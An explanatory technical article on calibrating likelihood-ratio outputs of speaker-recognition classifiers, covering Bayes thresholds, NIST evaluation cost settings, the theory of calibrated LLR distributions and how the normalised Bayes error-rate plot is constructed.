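# Calibration of likelihood ratios from classifiers and the normalised Bayes error-rate plot

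## Scores, likelihood ratios and decision thresholds

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis. Some automatic classifiers output such a ratio instead of a yes or no. The output is calibrated if a user who takes it at face value makes decisions as good as the output allows, whatever the prior odds and however serious each kind of mistake is. The normalised Bayes error-rate plot is a graph for checking calibration over a wide range of these conditions. Brümmer's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring, refining and calibrating speaker and language information extracted from speech* (2010), worked out the theory behind the plot, and *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011) described free software for drawing it. Both works come from speaker recognition, but the method suits any detector that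 chooses between two classes.

### The detection task

In speaker verification, a system has to determine whether the same person spoke in two speech samples. Each pair of samples is a trial, called a target trial if the speaker is the same and a non-target trial if the speakers are different. The evaluator knows the correct label for each trial, but the system isn't given it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public evaluations of this task since 1996, most recently in 2024, according to the organisers of a session on these evaluations at the Odyssey 2026 speaker recognition workshop.

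Each trial ends in a decision to accept or reject the claim that the speakers match. The miss rate is the share of target trials that are wrongly rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-target trials that are wrongly accepted. Because each rate is calculated from only one type of trial, neither depends on the mix of target and non-target trials in the test set.

The system could make the decision itself, but Brümmer objects that this builds one particular weighing of the two errors into the software. The user can neither see nor change that weighing, and may notice only that the system seems oddly biased towards rejecting. If the system outputs a score instead, the user picks a threshold and accepts whatever lies above it. A score is any number that is larger when the evidence better supports the target class, so its scale is arbitrary. For example, one component of the system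 that ABC (2010), a team from South Africa, the Czech Republic and Canada, entered for NIST's evaluation that year started from the cosine of the angle between two vectors, one for each recording. A cosine of 0.4 might be strong or weak evidence, and the only way to find out is to run the system on a large set of labelled trials.

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is a score with a fixed scale. It is the natural logarithm of the probability of the evidence given a target trial, where the speakers match, divided by its probability given a non-target trial, where they differ. At an LLR of zero, the evidence is equally probable either way. At 2.3 it is about ten times more probable if the speakers match, and at 6.9 about a thousand times. Negative values favour different speakers by the same factors. An LLR can take any real value, so *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific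 Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, a 2026 paper on detecting synthetic speech, converts detector outputs between 0 and 1 before using them as LLRs.

### The Bayes threshold

Let π be the prior, meaning the probability that a trial is a target trial before anyone has looked at the evidence E. Bayes' rule in its odds form is then:

P(target | E) / P(non-target | E) = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π)

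The posterior odds, which take the evidence into account, are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the prior odds of a single speaker are 1 to 1000 and the likelihood ratio is 100, the posterior odds are 1 to 10. The evidence supports a single speaker quite firmly, but two different speakers are still ten times more probable.

To get from odds to a decision one needs the costs of the errors. Write Cmiss for the cost of a miss and Cfa for the cost of a false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing (a simplification that loses no generality, as Brümmer and de Villiers point out). Rejecting the trial has an expected cost of Cmiss × P(target | E). Accepting it has an expected cost of Cfa × P(non-target | E). Accepting is therefore at least as cheap whenever the posterior odds reach Cfa / Cmiss. Put the right-hand side of Bayes' rule in place of the posterior odds, take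 logarithms, move the prior across, and the rule becomes:

accept if LLR ≥ log(Cfa / Cmiss) − log(π / (1 − π))

The right-hand side is the Bayes threshold. The prior and the costs determine it completely, and no property of the classifier enters into it.

The threshold can vary widely with the prior and the costs, as two invented examples show. Suppose 99 out of 100 callers to a bank's telephone line are who they claim to be, and letting in an impostor costs 100 times as much as turning away a customer. The threshold is log 100 − log 99, or about 0.01. The high prior and the high cost of a false alarm almost cancel, so the bank should accept a caller whenever the evidence even slightly favours the claimed identity. In the second example, an investigator searches an archive in which one recording in 10,000 is of the wanted person, and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold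 is log(1/100) + log 9999, or about 4.6. Even with such a high cost for misses, the investigator should accept a recording only if the evidence is at least about 100 times as probable under a match as under a non-match.

The threshold can also be negative. *QBFF* (2026), a paper on detecting spoofed speech, uses a common benchmark setting in which genuine speech is the target class and has a prior of 0.95, and accepting a fake is weighted ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine recording. The threshold is then log 10 − log 19, or about −0.64. A detector under those settings should accept a recording even when the evidence leans slightly towards fake, because fakes are assumed to be so rare.

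Under this rule, the classifier supplies the LLR, which depends only on the evidence, and the user supplies the prior and the costs, which depend only on the application. Brümmer compares access control, where most claims are honest and the prior is high, with searching a database, where the prior may be very low. The same verifier can serve both if it outputs an LLR. If it outputs a posterior probability, that already includes a prior, which the user would have to remove before applying their own. The verifier also could not work out the right prior by itself. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021), a tutorial on the decision stage of verification, points out that neither the two speech samples nor the usual training data contain the prior.

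Users may object that they don't know their prior. Many instead choose the score threshold that accepts a fixed share of non-target trials, say 1%, on a set of recordings collected for the purpose. The tutorial accepts that this is easier but argues that it is no safer, because the rate holds exactly only on the recordings used to set it, and a badly chosen false-alarm rate does the same damage as a badly chosen prior or cost. This seems right, since anyone who chooses 1% is making an assumption about how common impostors are and how much they matter, without stating it for colleagues to dispute.

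### The detection cost function and what a single threshold tests

The standard measure of how good a set of decisions is follows from the same quantities. It is the detection cost function (DCF):

DCF = π × Cmiss × Pmiss + (1 − π) × Cfa × Pfa

Here Pmiss and Pfa are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate that the evaluator measures on labelled trials. The prior in the formula describes the imagined application and does not depend on the proportion of targets in the test set. *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)* (Martin and Greenberg, 2010) lists 708 target and 29,665 non-target trials for one part of the evaluation, so 2.3% of those trials were targets. The prior in the cost function was 0.1%.

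From 1997 to 2010 NIST ranked systems by the DCF of hard decisions. Participants submitted a score and an accept or reject decision for every trial, and they knew the prior and the costs in advance. In its evaluation plan, NIST (2010) justified requiring decisions on the grounds that finding the threshold is a necessary part of any speaker detection system and a hard research problem in itself. The test detected misplaced thresholds but very little else, and replacing the decisions with LLRs does not change this as long as the threshold stays fixed and known.

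Brümmer and de Villiers show why in one line. Suppose a participant has an uncalibrated score s and has found by trial and error that accepting when s ≥ γ works well for the announced prior and costs. Let η be the Bayes threshold for those settings. The participant submits

s − γ + η

and calls it an LLR. The evaluator compares it with η. But s − γ + η ≥ η holds exactly when s ≥ γ, so every decision comes out as before and the DCF is identical. A bare shift has passed the test, and the submitted numbers need not be likelihood ratios in any sense.

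A score shifted to suit one Bayes threshold does not work as a log likelihood ratio at other thresholds. A raw cosine score, for example, cannot exceed 1. If the best cut is γ = 0.3 for a Bayes threshold of 2.29, the participant adds 1.99 to every score, which raises the maximum to 2.99. A user whose application calls for a threshold of 6.9 will then reject every trial, including recordings that match perfectly, although the cosines may separate the two classes well. If scores instead run into the thousands, raising the threshold from 2.29 to 6.9 changes hardly any decisions, even though the user meant to require a hundred times more evidence.

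Brümmer treated the scores of a typical uncalibrated speaker detector as log-likelihood ratios (LLRs) and counted errors on about a hundred thousand trials while varying the prior, weighting the two types of error equally. The detector helped when the prior log odds were above roughly −2. Below that, a user would have made fewer errors by using the prior alone. A measurement at a single setting would not have shown where this change occurred. Shifting the scores by a constant is enough when the evaluator uses one threshold, but when the threshold varies, the scale of the scores and the finer shape of their relation to the evidence also matter.

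### The 2010 change of operating point

For more than a decade this was a theoretical worry, because NIST kept the threshold fixed. It set Cmiss to 10, Cfa to 1 and the prior to 0.01 in every evaluation up to 2008. In 2010 it set both costs to 1 and the prior to 0.001 for the core test, which every participant in the main evaluation had to take, and for one other test condition. Brümmer calls the idea "crazy" and credits it to George Doddington, a long-standing organiser of the evaluations.

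The two settings are easiest to compare by their effective priors. An effective prior combines the prior with the error costs. It is the prior that would give the same threshold if both errors had equal costs. The effective prior fell from about 0.092 in the first setting to 0.001 in the second.

| | Up to 2008 | Core test, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 1 |
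| Prior | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Effective prior | about 0.092 | 0.001 |
| Bayes threshold (LLR) | about 2.3 | about 6.9 |
| Same threshold as a likelihood ratio | 9.9 | 999 |

Under the old parameters, accepting a trial as a match required evidence about ten times more probable under the target hypothesis than under the alternative. The new parameters raised that ratio to about a thousand. Consider a hypothetical system whose existing threshold gives a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its DCF under the old parameters is about 0.02, a fifth of the 0.1 that a participant would get by rejecting every trial without listening to it. Under the new parameters its DCF is about 0.01, which is about ten times the DCF of rejecting everything (0.001). Martin and Greenberg expected the best thresholds under the new function to give false-alarm rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

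Brümmer and de Villiers, who both worked on the ABC entry, recall that participants were initially "at a loss as to how to calibrate their systems". The old habit of tuning a threshold on earlier data had also become impractical, because at so high a threshold the existing trial lists contained few or no false alarms to count. ABC built longer lists and fitted a mapping from scores to LLRs rather than searching for one cut-off. In fitting it, the team gave most of the weight to the region around the new threshold, and then made its decisions at 6.9. To check the result, the team plotted the normalised DCF for priors from 0.001% to 50%. These curves were an early form of the normalised Bayes error-rate plot. Brümmer had an older graph for the purpose, but it covered a narrower range of operating points, and according to the dissertation, Doddington's change was the reason for devising a new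 one.

In *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation*, Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2011) found reduced false-alarm rates in many of the systems. Brümmer concedes that the recognisers could do more than anyone had believed.

NIST (2012) then changed the rules to match, requiring every score to be an LLR and applying the thresholds itself instead of collecting decisions. It used two thresholds, log 99 and log 999, or about 4.6 and 6.9, and averaged the costs at the two, partly to make calibration matter over a wider range. NIST (2024) keeps this arrangement with priors of 0.01 and 0.005, which put the thresholds at about 4.6 and 5.3. These are only 0.7 apart, compared with 2.3 in 2012, so a participant who shifts a badly scaled score to suit one threshold has a fair chance of performing acceptably at the other.

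## What it means for a likelihood ratio to be calibrated

A participant can pass a test at one threshold by shifting a score, but an output that works at every threshold must be calibrated. Suppose a calibrated system outputs a likelihood ratio of 10. Treated as evidence, that output is ten times as probable when the speakers match as when they differ. The same relationship must hold for 0.5, 1000 and every other value the system can output. Researchers summarise this property as "the likelihood ratio of the likelihood ratio is the likelihood ratio". They also call it idempotence, the mathematical term for an operation that changes nothing when applied a second time.

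The idea is older than speaker recognition. In *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios*, Morrison (2024) traces the wording to a 1973 work by Birdsall. The statistician I. J. Good credits the result to Alan Turing. It is the seventh of fourteen theorems in Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, which the US National Security Agency released in 2011.

The condition matters because it affects decisions. A user who sees only the output r should compare the likelihood ratio of r with the Bayes threshold. If that ratio is r, the user can compare r itself with the threshold, and no other rule based on the output has a lower expected loss, whatever the prior and the losses assigned to errors. Now suppose that outputs of 10 are only three times as probable in target trials as in non-target trials. Users whose thresholds, as likelihood ratios, lie between 3 and 10 will accept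 these trials when they should reject them. Users with thresholds of 2 or 50 will still make the right decision on these trials, so they won't notice a problem.

### Deriving the property

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, split a recogniser into two steps. The first step turns the two speech samples into some quantity s, which may be a single score or something richer. In the second, a statistical model M assigns s a probability under each hypothesis, and the system outputs the ratio:

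r = P(s | target, M) / P(s | non-target, M)

With a prior π, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a target:

P(target | s) = πr / (πr + 1 − π)

On the right-hand side, s appears only inside r. Someone who knows r but has lost s therefore arrives at the same posterior as someone who still has s, so P(target | s) = P(target | r). Write both sides as odds. The left side becomes the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of s, and the right side becomes the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of r. The prior odds cancel, which leaves:

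r = P(s | target) / P(s | non-target) = P(r | target) / P(r | non-target)

The result also holds for the logarithm x = log r. Changing from r to x multiplies both probability densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

Good (1985), in *Weight of Evidence*, gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded so that a six comes up one third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so its likelihood ratio is 2. If the other five faces remain equally probable, each has a ratio of 4/5. A system that outputs these ratios gives 4/5 for any of those five faces. The probability of that output is 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, and 2/3 divided by 5/6 is again 4/5, so grouping the five faces loses no information about whether the die is loaded.

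### Testing it on labelled trials

The derivation uses the same model on both sides of the equation. Any system that computes its ratios in this way will therefore satisfy the property as long as its own model supplies the probabilities, even if the model is badly wrong about speech. To get a real test, van Leeuwen and Brümmer take the probabilities on the right from observation instead. They run the system on an independent set of labelled trials, O, and ask whether

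r ≈ P(r | target, O) / P(r | non-target, O)

A system's likelihood ratios can be miscalibrated. For example, a system might be tested on 10,000 target trials and 10,000 non-target trials and give 500 of the targets ratios between 9 and 11. If it is calibrated, about 50 non-targets should fall in the same range. If 170 do, the correct likelihood ratio for outputs around 10 is only about 3.

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer point out that the formula is not yet a practical recipe, because it does not specify how to turn a finite list of outputs into probabilities or how to measure the disagreement. Counting alone cannot supply the probabilities, since outputs on a continuous scale seldom repeat exactly. A typical value of r occurs once in the test set, in either a target or a non-target trial, so the raw counts give a ratio of infinity or zero, and practically no system would be judged calibrated. The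 evaluator has to smooth the counts, for example by grouping outputs into bins as above, and different ways of smoothing give somewhat different answers.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, generalise from this difficulty and argue that a classifier can be calibrated only with respect to a reference distribution. This is a probability model of future data that the evaluator builds from a data set and some assumptions and is prepared to trust. They reject the usual appeal to the "true distribution" of the data as ill-defined, since nobody knows it outside simulations. The same classifier may be calibrated with respect to one reference distribution and miscalibrated with respect to another. Their argument concerns posterior probabilities, but it also applies to likelihood ratios, because each posterior corresponds to exactly one likelihood ratio once the prior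 is fixed.

Not everyone uses this vocabulary. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, define calibration by the "true" distribution of the LLRs. The disagreement makes little difference to an evaluator with real recordings, because estimating the true distribution takes the same data and assumptions as building a reference. The choice of trials matters more, and a claim that a system is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies them. A verifier may be calibrated for long telephone calls but poorly calibrated for short ones, and Ferrer and Ramos note that calibration seems to suffer more than discrimination when conditions change.

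### What follows for the two distributions

Multiplying out the defining equation gives

P(r | target) = r × P(r | non-target)

If a system is calibrated, the distribution of its outputs for one class determines the distribution for the other. A developer who changes the distribution for target trials must therefore also change the one for non-target trials to keep the system calibrated.

When both sides are summed over all possible values of r, the left side is a sum of probabilities and equals 1. The right side is the mean of r over non-target trials, so that mean is also 1. Dividing by r before summing shows in the same way that the mean of 1/r over target trials is 1. For the mean LLR, only the sign is constrained: it cannot be negative over target trials or positive over non-target trials.

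According to Good, Turing discovered the first of these results in 1940 or 1941. It seems odd that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis should average 1 rather than less. With a fair die, the ratio in favour of loading is 2 for a six and 4/5 for any other number, so the average is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. Most throws count against loading, but the larger ratio for a six brings the average up to 1. The distribution has to be lopsided in this way, with many ratios below 1 and a few large ones.

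A mean of 1 also limits false alarms. If more than one non-target trial in 999 had a ratio of 999 or above, those trials alone would raise the mean above 1. Any calibrated system therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.1% at the threshold of 999 that NIST introduced in 2010, however poor it is at telling speakers apart.

### The Gaussian case

Since one distribution fixes the other, assuming a shape for the first determines the second. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer assume that the LLRs of non-target trials follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and variance σ². To get the density for targets, multiply the non-target density by the likelihood ratio, which is e^x. The exponent becomes

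x − (x − m)² / 2σ²

Completing the square turns this into

−(x − (m + σ²))² / 2σ² + m + σ²/2

The first term describes another Gaussian with the same variance, whose mean is higher by σ². The remaining terms do not depend on x and only multiply the whole curve by a constant. Because the area under a probability density is 1, the constant must be 1, and so m + σ²/2 = 0. The non-target mean is therefore −σ²/2 and the target mean is +σ²/2. Writing μ for the target mean, the complete solution is:

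- non-target LLRs have mean −μ and variance 2μ
- target LLRs have mean +μ and variance 2μ

The two curves mirror each other around zero, so a threshold of zero gives equal miss and false-alarm rates. Their common value is the equal error rate, a standard measure of how well a recogniser separates the classes. It is the share of the target curve that lies below zero:

equal error rate = Φ(−μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

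Suppose μ = 4.5 and σ = 3, which satisfy the condition σ² = 2μ. The equal error rate is Φ(−1.5), or about 6.7%. Morrison uses the same pair of curves and shows how to check them by dividing one density by the other. At x = 2, the exponent is −(2 − 4.5)²/18 = −0.35 for targets and −(2 + 4.5)²/18 = −2.35 for non-targets. The difference is the log of the density ratio, and it equals 2, the same as x. The two are equal at every other value of x as well.

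The example also shows why the mean of 1 is hard to use as a test. Good recommended it as a check on likelihood ratio calculations, and it works well for a die. In the Gaussian example, a typical non-target trial has a ratio of about 0.01, and half of the mean comes from the roughly one non-target trial in 740 with an LLR above 4.5. A test set of 200 non-target trials will usually contain no trial that high, and the mean ratio across sets without one averages about 0.5, even though the system is perfectly calibrated.

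This solution has only one free parameter, so the equal error rate determines σ, then μ, and then both curves. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer used these relations to build a calibration method. Noé and colleagues add that μ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are.

Good's list contains one reason to expect real LLRs to look like this, again due to Turing. If the evidence consists of many small independent pieces, the total LLR is approximately Gaussian under either hypothesis. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer, however, conclude that well-calibrated LLRs from real systems will not be Gaussian. Equal variances imply a slope of −1 on the detection error trade-off plot, a graph of miss rate against false-alarm rate with specially scaled axes, and they write that real data do not show this slope. Yet in a footnote they report an average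 slope of −0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.06, for their own experiment, which used 25 sets of trials with speech segments of various lengths. They had noticed that the type of recogniser they used tends to give more Gaussian-looking scores than older designs, so the fit probably depends on the technology.

Calibrated LLRs do not have to follow a Gaussian distribution. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer note that mixtures of Gaussians with different means, each with the matching variance, also satisfy the calibration condition. A test set that combines clear and noisy recordings could therefore give calibrated LLRs with quite irregular distributions.

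### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination, the ability of an output to separate the two classes, is different from calibration. Morrison plots four Gaussian systems that are all perfectly calibrated. The last column of the table below gives their log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), an overall measure. Lower is better, and a system that ignores its input has a Cllr of 1.

| σ | μ | Equal error rate | Cllr |
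|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.7% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.3% | 0.09 |

As σ shrinks to zero, the two curves merge into a single spike at zero. This spike corresponds to the default system, which outputs an LLR of zero for every trial. That output has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the log of their ratio is zero, which matches the output. The system is therefore perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because its user decides on the prior alone.

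A less extreme system can be calibrated and still discard much of the information in its input. Suppose someone watching Good's die reports only whether the result is odd or even. An even result has probability 0.6 with the loaded die and 0.5 with the fair one, so its ratio is 1.2, and an odd result has a ratio of 0.8. Both ratios are correct for the evidence reported, but a person who saw the six would have had a ratio of 2. As Ferrer and Ramos explain, calibration guarantees that face-value decisions are the best anyone can make from the system's output, but someone with access to the input may well be able to use a better rule.

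Forensic scientists disagree about what this means in court. Vergeer (2026), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, assumes that all the types of system compared are well calibrated, and still finds that some perform better than others. Systems that first reduce the measurements to a single similarity score usually give less extreme ratios, and can perform worse than systems that model the measurements directly. Critics object that the same measurements should not yield two different ratios, and that a similarity score may ignore how rare the matching features are. Vergeer answers that every type of system in the comparison performs better than the prior alone.

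The die example supports Vergeer on the first objection, because 2 and 1.2 are both correct ratios for the same throw, given what each observer knows. The second objection is harder to dismiss. If the score reflects only similarity, a suspect with a common voice gets the same ratio as one with a rare voice whenever their scores are equal. That ratio can be right on average over all such suspects and still overstate the evidence against the one with the common voice. Checking calibration over the whole set of trials cannot reveal this error.

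Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration should not be used to choose between finished systems. They simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier on a hard task and an overconfident one on an easier task. The two tied on cross-entropy, a measure of the overall quality of probabilities, and the overconfident one did better on the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, so choosing the calibrated one would have gained nothing on either measure. The argument is convincing for a buyer who must take a system as it is. A developer still needs to know whether calibration or discrimination is poor, because a simple transformation of the output can often repair poor calibration, while poor discrimination calls for a better recogniser or better recordings.

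### More than two classes

The definition so far depends on there being two hypotheses, because a single ratio compares only two. Identifying which of ten languages someone is speaking requires ten likelihoods, one for each language. Noé and colleagues extend the property to this case. Multiplying all the likelihoods by the same constant changes no conclusion, so with D classes only D − 1 numbers carry information. They choose these numbers with a transformation from the statistics of proportions, the isometric log-ratio. For three classes with likelihoods w1, w2 and w3, the two numbers are

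(1/√2) × log(w1 / w2) and (1/√6) × log(w1 × w2 / w3²)

The first number compares class 1 with class 2, and the second compares those two together with class 3. With two classes, only the first number remains, and it is the ordinary LLR multiplied by 1/√2. Bayes' rule also stays simple, because the transformed posterior is the sum of the transformed prior and the transformed likelihoods.

Calibration is then defined as before. A system is calibrated if treating its vector of D − 1 numbers as the evidence, finding the vector's probability density under each class and transforming those densities gives back the original vector. Also as before, if a calibrated system's vectors are Gaussian for one class, they are Gaussian for all the others with the same covariance matrix, which describes their spread in every direction. That matrix determines all the means. It has one free number for each pair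 of classes, which makes 1 for two classes, 3 for three and 45 for ten.

Noé and colleagues used this solution to design a classifier, training a neural network to map the data onto Gaussians of the required form. The classifier identified 94.4% of images of handwritten digits correctly. Quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical method, identified 96.2% correctly but gave much worse probabilities, with a cross-entropy of 0.86 compared with 0.22 for the new classifier. Lower cross-entropy is better, and treating all ten digits as equally probable gives a cross-entropy of 2.30.

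The extension to three or more classes supplies a definition and a family of distributions that satisfy it, but it still lacks a tool that evaluators have for two classes. With two classes, an algorithm can find the best recalibration that preserves the order of the outputs, which separates the loss due to poor calibration from the loss due to poor discrimination. Noé and colleagues know of no equivalent for three or more classes, so they reported accuracy alongside cross-entropy as a rough substitute.

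## How the plot is constructed

To test calibration through decisions, an evaluator has to apply many thresholds to the same LLRs and count the errors at each one. An application has three settings (a prior and two costs), and a graph of error against all three would be unreadable, so Brümmer and de Villiers first reduce them to one.

### One number for the prior and the costs

The Bayes threshold depends only on the product of the prior odds and the cost ratio Cmiss / Cfa. Doubling the cost of a miss lowers the threshold exactly as much as doubling the prior odds does. An evaluator can therefore set both costs to 1 and adjust the prior to make up for it. The adjusted prior is the effective prior p:

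p = π × Cmiss / (π × Cmiss + (1 − π) × Cfa)

In terms of odds, the rule is to multiply the prior odds by Cmiss / Cfa. *Source code for hyperion.metrics.utils* (Villalba, 2018) does this and then converts the result back to a probability.

For NIST's settings up to 2008 (a prior of 0.01 and costs of 10 and 1), the numerator is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and the denominator is 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09, so the effective prior is about 0.092.

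The substitution leaves the threshold alone. Write x for the log odds of the effective prior:

x = log(p / (1 − p)) = log(π / (1 − π)) + log(Cmiss / Cfa)

The value x is the Bayes threshold with its sign reversed. For NIST's old settings, x is log(0.1 / 0.99), or −2.29, and the threshold is 2.29 as before. Every trial therefore gets the same decision, and the miss and false-alarm rates don't change.

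The cost does change, but only by a constant factor. Multiplying p by the denominator of its own definition gives π × Cmiss, and multiplying 1 − p by it gives (1 − π) × Cfa. Hence:

DCF = (π × Cmiss + (1 − π) × Cfa) × (p × Pmiss + (1 − p) × Pfa)

For the hypothetical system with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the old NIST settings make the first bracket 1.09 and the second 0.0183, which multiply to the DCF of about 0.02. The first bracket depends only on the settings, so it is 1.09 for every system, and the second bracket ranks systems in the same order as the DCF. Brümmer also gives a version that fixes the prior at 0.5 and puts everything into the costs.

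Quite different applications now fall on a single scale:

| Application | Prior | Cmiss : Cfa | Effective prior p | x | Bayes threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST core test, 2010 | 0.001 | 1 : 1 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 6.91 |
| Archive search | 0.0001 | 100 : 1 | 0.0099 | −4.61 | 4.61 |
| NIST up to 2008 | 0.01 | 10 : 1 | 0.092 | −2.29 | 2.29 |
| Bank telephone line | 0.99 | 1 : 100 | 0.497 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
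| Spoofing benchmark | 0.95 | 1 : 10 | 0.655 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

The effective prior includes the extra weight given to misses, so it differs from the actual frequency of the wanted person's recordings. In the archive, one recording in 10,000 is of the wanted person, but the effective prior is about one in 100. An error rate calculated from the effective prior therefore differs from the share of recordings that the investigator gets wrong. With a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the investigator makes a wrong decision on about 0.1% of the recordings, but the error rate at the effective prior is about 0.3%.

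### The error rate at one operating point

The second bracket in the formula for the DCF is the quantity to plot. Brümmer and de Villiers call it the empirical Bayes error rate:

error rate at p = p × Pmiss(−x) + (1 − p) × Pfa(−x)

Pmiss(−x) is the share of target trials with an LLR below −x, and Pfa(−x) is the share of non-target trials with an LLR of −x or more.

The effective prior sets the threshold in this formula and also weights the two kinds of error, so the formula assumes that users know their own prior. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* explains how to drop that assumption by using the mistaken prior in the threshold and the true frequency in the weights. A user who is certain that every speaker matches, for example, will accept everyone, and will be wrong every time if all the speakers are impostors. The tutorial leaves out the effect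 of mistaken priors when it measures a verifier, on the grounds that a verifier's score should not depend on its user's mistakes.

In statistics textbooks, the "Bayes error rate" is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a problem with the given features. It is a property of the problem, so better engineering cannot reduce it. Brümmer uses the name for the error rate that results from making Bayes decisions with whatever LLRs a system outputs, which is high if the LLRs are bad. This rate can reach 1 in the worst case, whereas the textbook rate never exceeds the probability of the rarer class, because always choosing the more common class achieves that error rate.

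The tutorial uses separate symbols for the error rate with perfectly calibrated likelihood ratios and for the actual error rate, which cannot be lower. The perfectly calibrated rate is the lowest achievable from the score alone. It may still be above the textbook minimum for the recordings, because they may contain information that the score has lost.

### The default system

At an effective prior of 0.001, rejecting every trial gives an error rate of 0.1%, so an error rate of 0.05% is only half that. To account for this, Brümmer and de Villiers use the default system, which gives every trial an LLR of zero, as the plot's reference.

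The default system accepts when 0 ≥ −x, which means whenever x is zero or more. If x is negative, it rejects everything. It then misses all the targets and raises no false alarms, so its error rate is p. If x is zero or positive, it accepts everything, and its error rate is 1 − p. In both cases this is the smaller of the two numbers:

error rate of the default system = min(p, 1 − p)

If a system's error rate at some operating point is higher than the error rate of deciding from the prior alone, its users would make fewer errors there by ignoring the system. Brümmer and de Villiers call such a system badly calibrated at that operating point.

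### The two axes

The horizontal axis shows x, the log odds, because a plain probability scale would squeeze the region of interest into a small space. On a 10-centimetre axis from p = 0 to p = 1, NIST's old operating point would be 9 millimetres from the left edge and the 2010 one a tenth of a millimetre from it. On the log-odds scale they are 4.6 units apart, and each increase of 2.3 units multiplies the effective prior odds by ten. The Bayes threshold is −x, so readers can also get it from the axis. Moving left means rarer targets or more heavily penalised false alarms, and so a stricter threshold.

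The horizontal axis can extend indefinitely in both directions. Brümmer's first example runs from −5 to 5, and the plots for the 2010 evaluation run from −10, where p is about 0.00005, to 0. Extending the axis much further is pointless because few or no errors remain there, and markers on the plot show where there are fewer than 30 errors of a given type.

The vertical axis has a similar problem. A useful system has an error rate between 0 and 0.5 at x = 0, but between 0 and 0.001 at x = −6.9. On a common scale, the whole left part of the curve would lie flat along the bottom. Brümmer and de Villiers therefore divide by the error rate of the default system:

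y = (p × Pmiss(−x) + (1 − p) × Pfa(−x)) / min(p, 1 − p)

The default system becomes the horizontal line y = 1. A value of 0.3 means that a user of the system makes 30% as many errors as they would by relying on the prior alone. The curve for the detector whose scores Brümmer used without calibration crosses y = 1 at about x = −2.

Dividing by the default system's error rate also cancels the constant factor between the DCF and the error rate, because that factor is the same for both systems. A user with unequal costs can therefore read y as a share of the default system's expected cost. Under the old NIST settings, for example, the default system rejects everything. The system with miss and false-alarm rates of 10% and 1% has about a fifth of the default system's DCF, and its error rate of 0.0183 is also about a fifth of the default system's 0.092.

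The tutorial makes small error rates visible by using a logarithmic vertical axis instead of dividing the error rate. The default system then looks like a pitched roof with its ridge at x = 0, so the reader has to judge the distance to a sloping line. Brümmer's earlier graph also plotted the undivided rate, which limited the range it could show.

### The formula on each side of zero

When x is negative, p is below 0.5 and the divisor is p. The miss rate then has a weight of 1, and the false-alarm rate has a weight of (1 − p) / p. Those are the odds against a target, which equal exp(−x), so:

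y = Pmiss(−x) + exp(−x) × Pfa(−x)

When x is positive, the divisor is 1 − p and the weights change places:

y = exp(x) × Pmiss(−x) + Pfa(−x)

At x = 0 both formulas reduce to the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. The curve is continuous there but has a corner, because the divisor switches from p to 1 − p. For a system with smooth score distributions, the slope jumps upwards at this point by the height of the curve. The corner comes from the normalisation and does not indicate a problem with the system.

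The effect of dividing is easiest to see on a system with no calibration fault, such as the earlier Gaussian example with μ = 4.5 and σ = 3:

| x | Bayes threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Error rate | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.13 |
| −2.3 | 2.3 | 23% | 1.2% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| −4.6 | 4.6 | 51% | 0.12% | 0.63% | 0.63 |
| −6.9 | 6.9 | 79% | 0.007% | 0.087% | 0.86 |

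The last column shows that the system is least useful when targets are rarest, even though the error rate falls by a factor of almost 80 from the top of the table to the bottom. When targets are rare, someone who decides without listening to the recordings also makes few errors, and at x = −6.9 the system removes only 14% of those errors. The values for positive x mirror these because the two distributions mirror each other.

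Equation 23 in the toolkit paper contains a misprint. Brümmer and de Villiers give the argument of both error rates as minus the inverse logit of x. The logit turns a probability into log odds, so its inverse turns x back into p, and the argument becomes −p, a number between −0.5 and 0 on this side of the plot. *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (Brümmer, Swart and van Leeuwen, 2014) gives the correct threshold, −x. The misprint probably goes back to the dissertation, where Brümmer writes the miss rate as a function of the effective prior instead of the threshold, which makes the inverse logit correct there. Code that followed the misprint would compare every LLR with a number close to zero. For the Gaussian system at x = −6.9, it would give a y of about 66 instead of 0.86.

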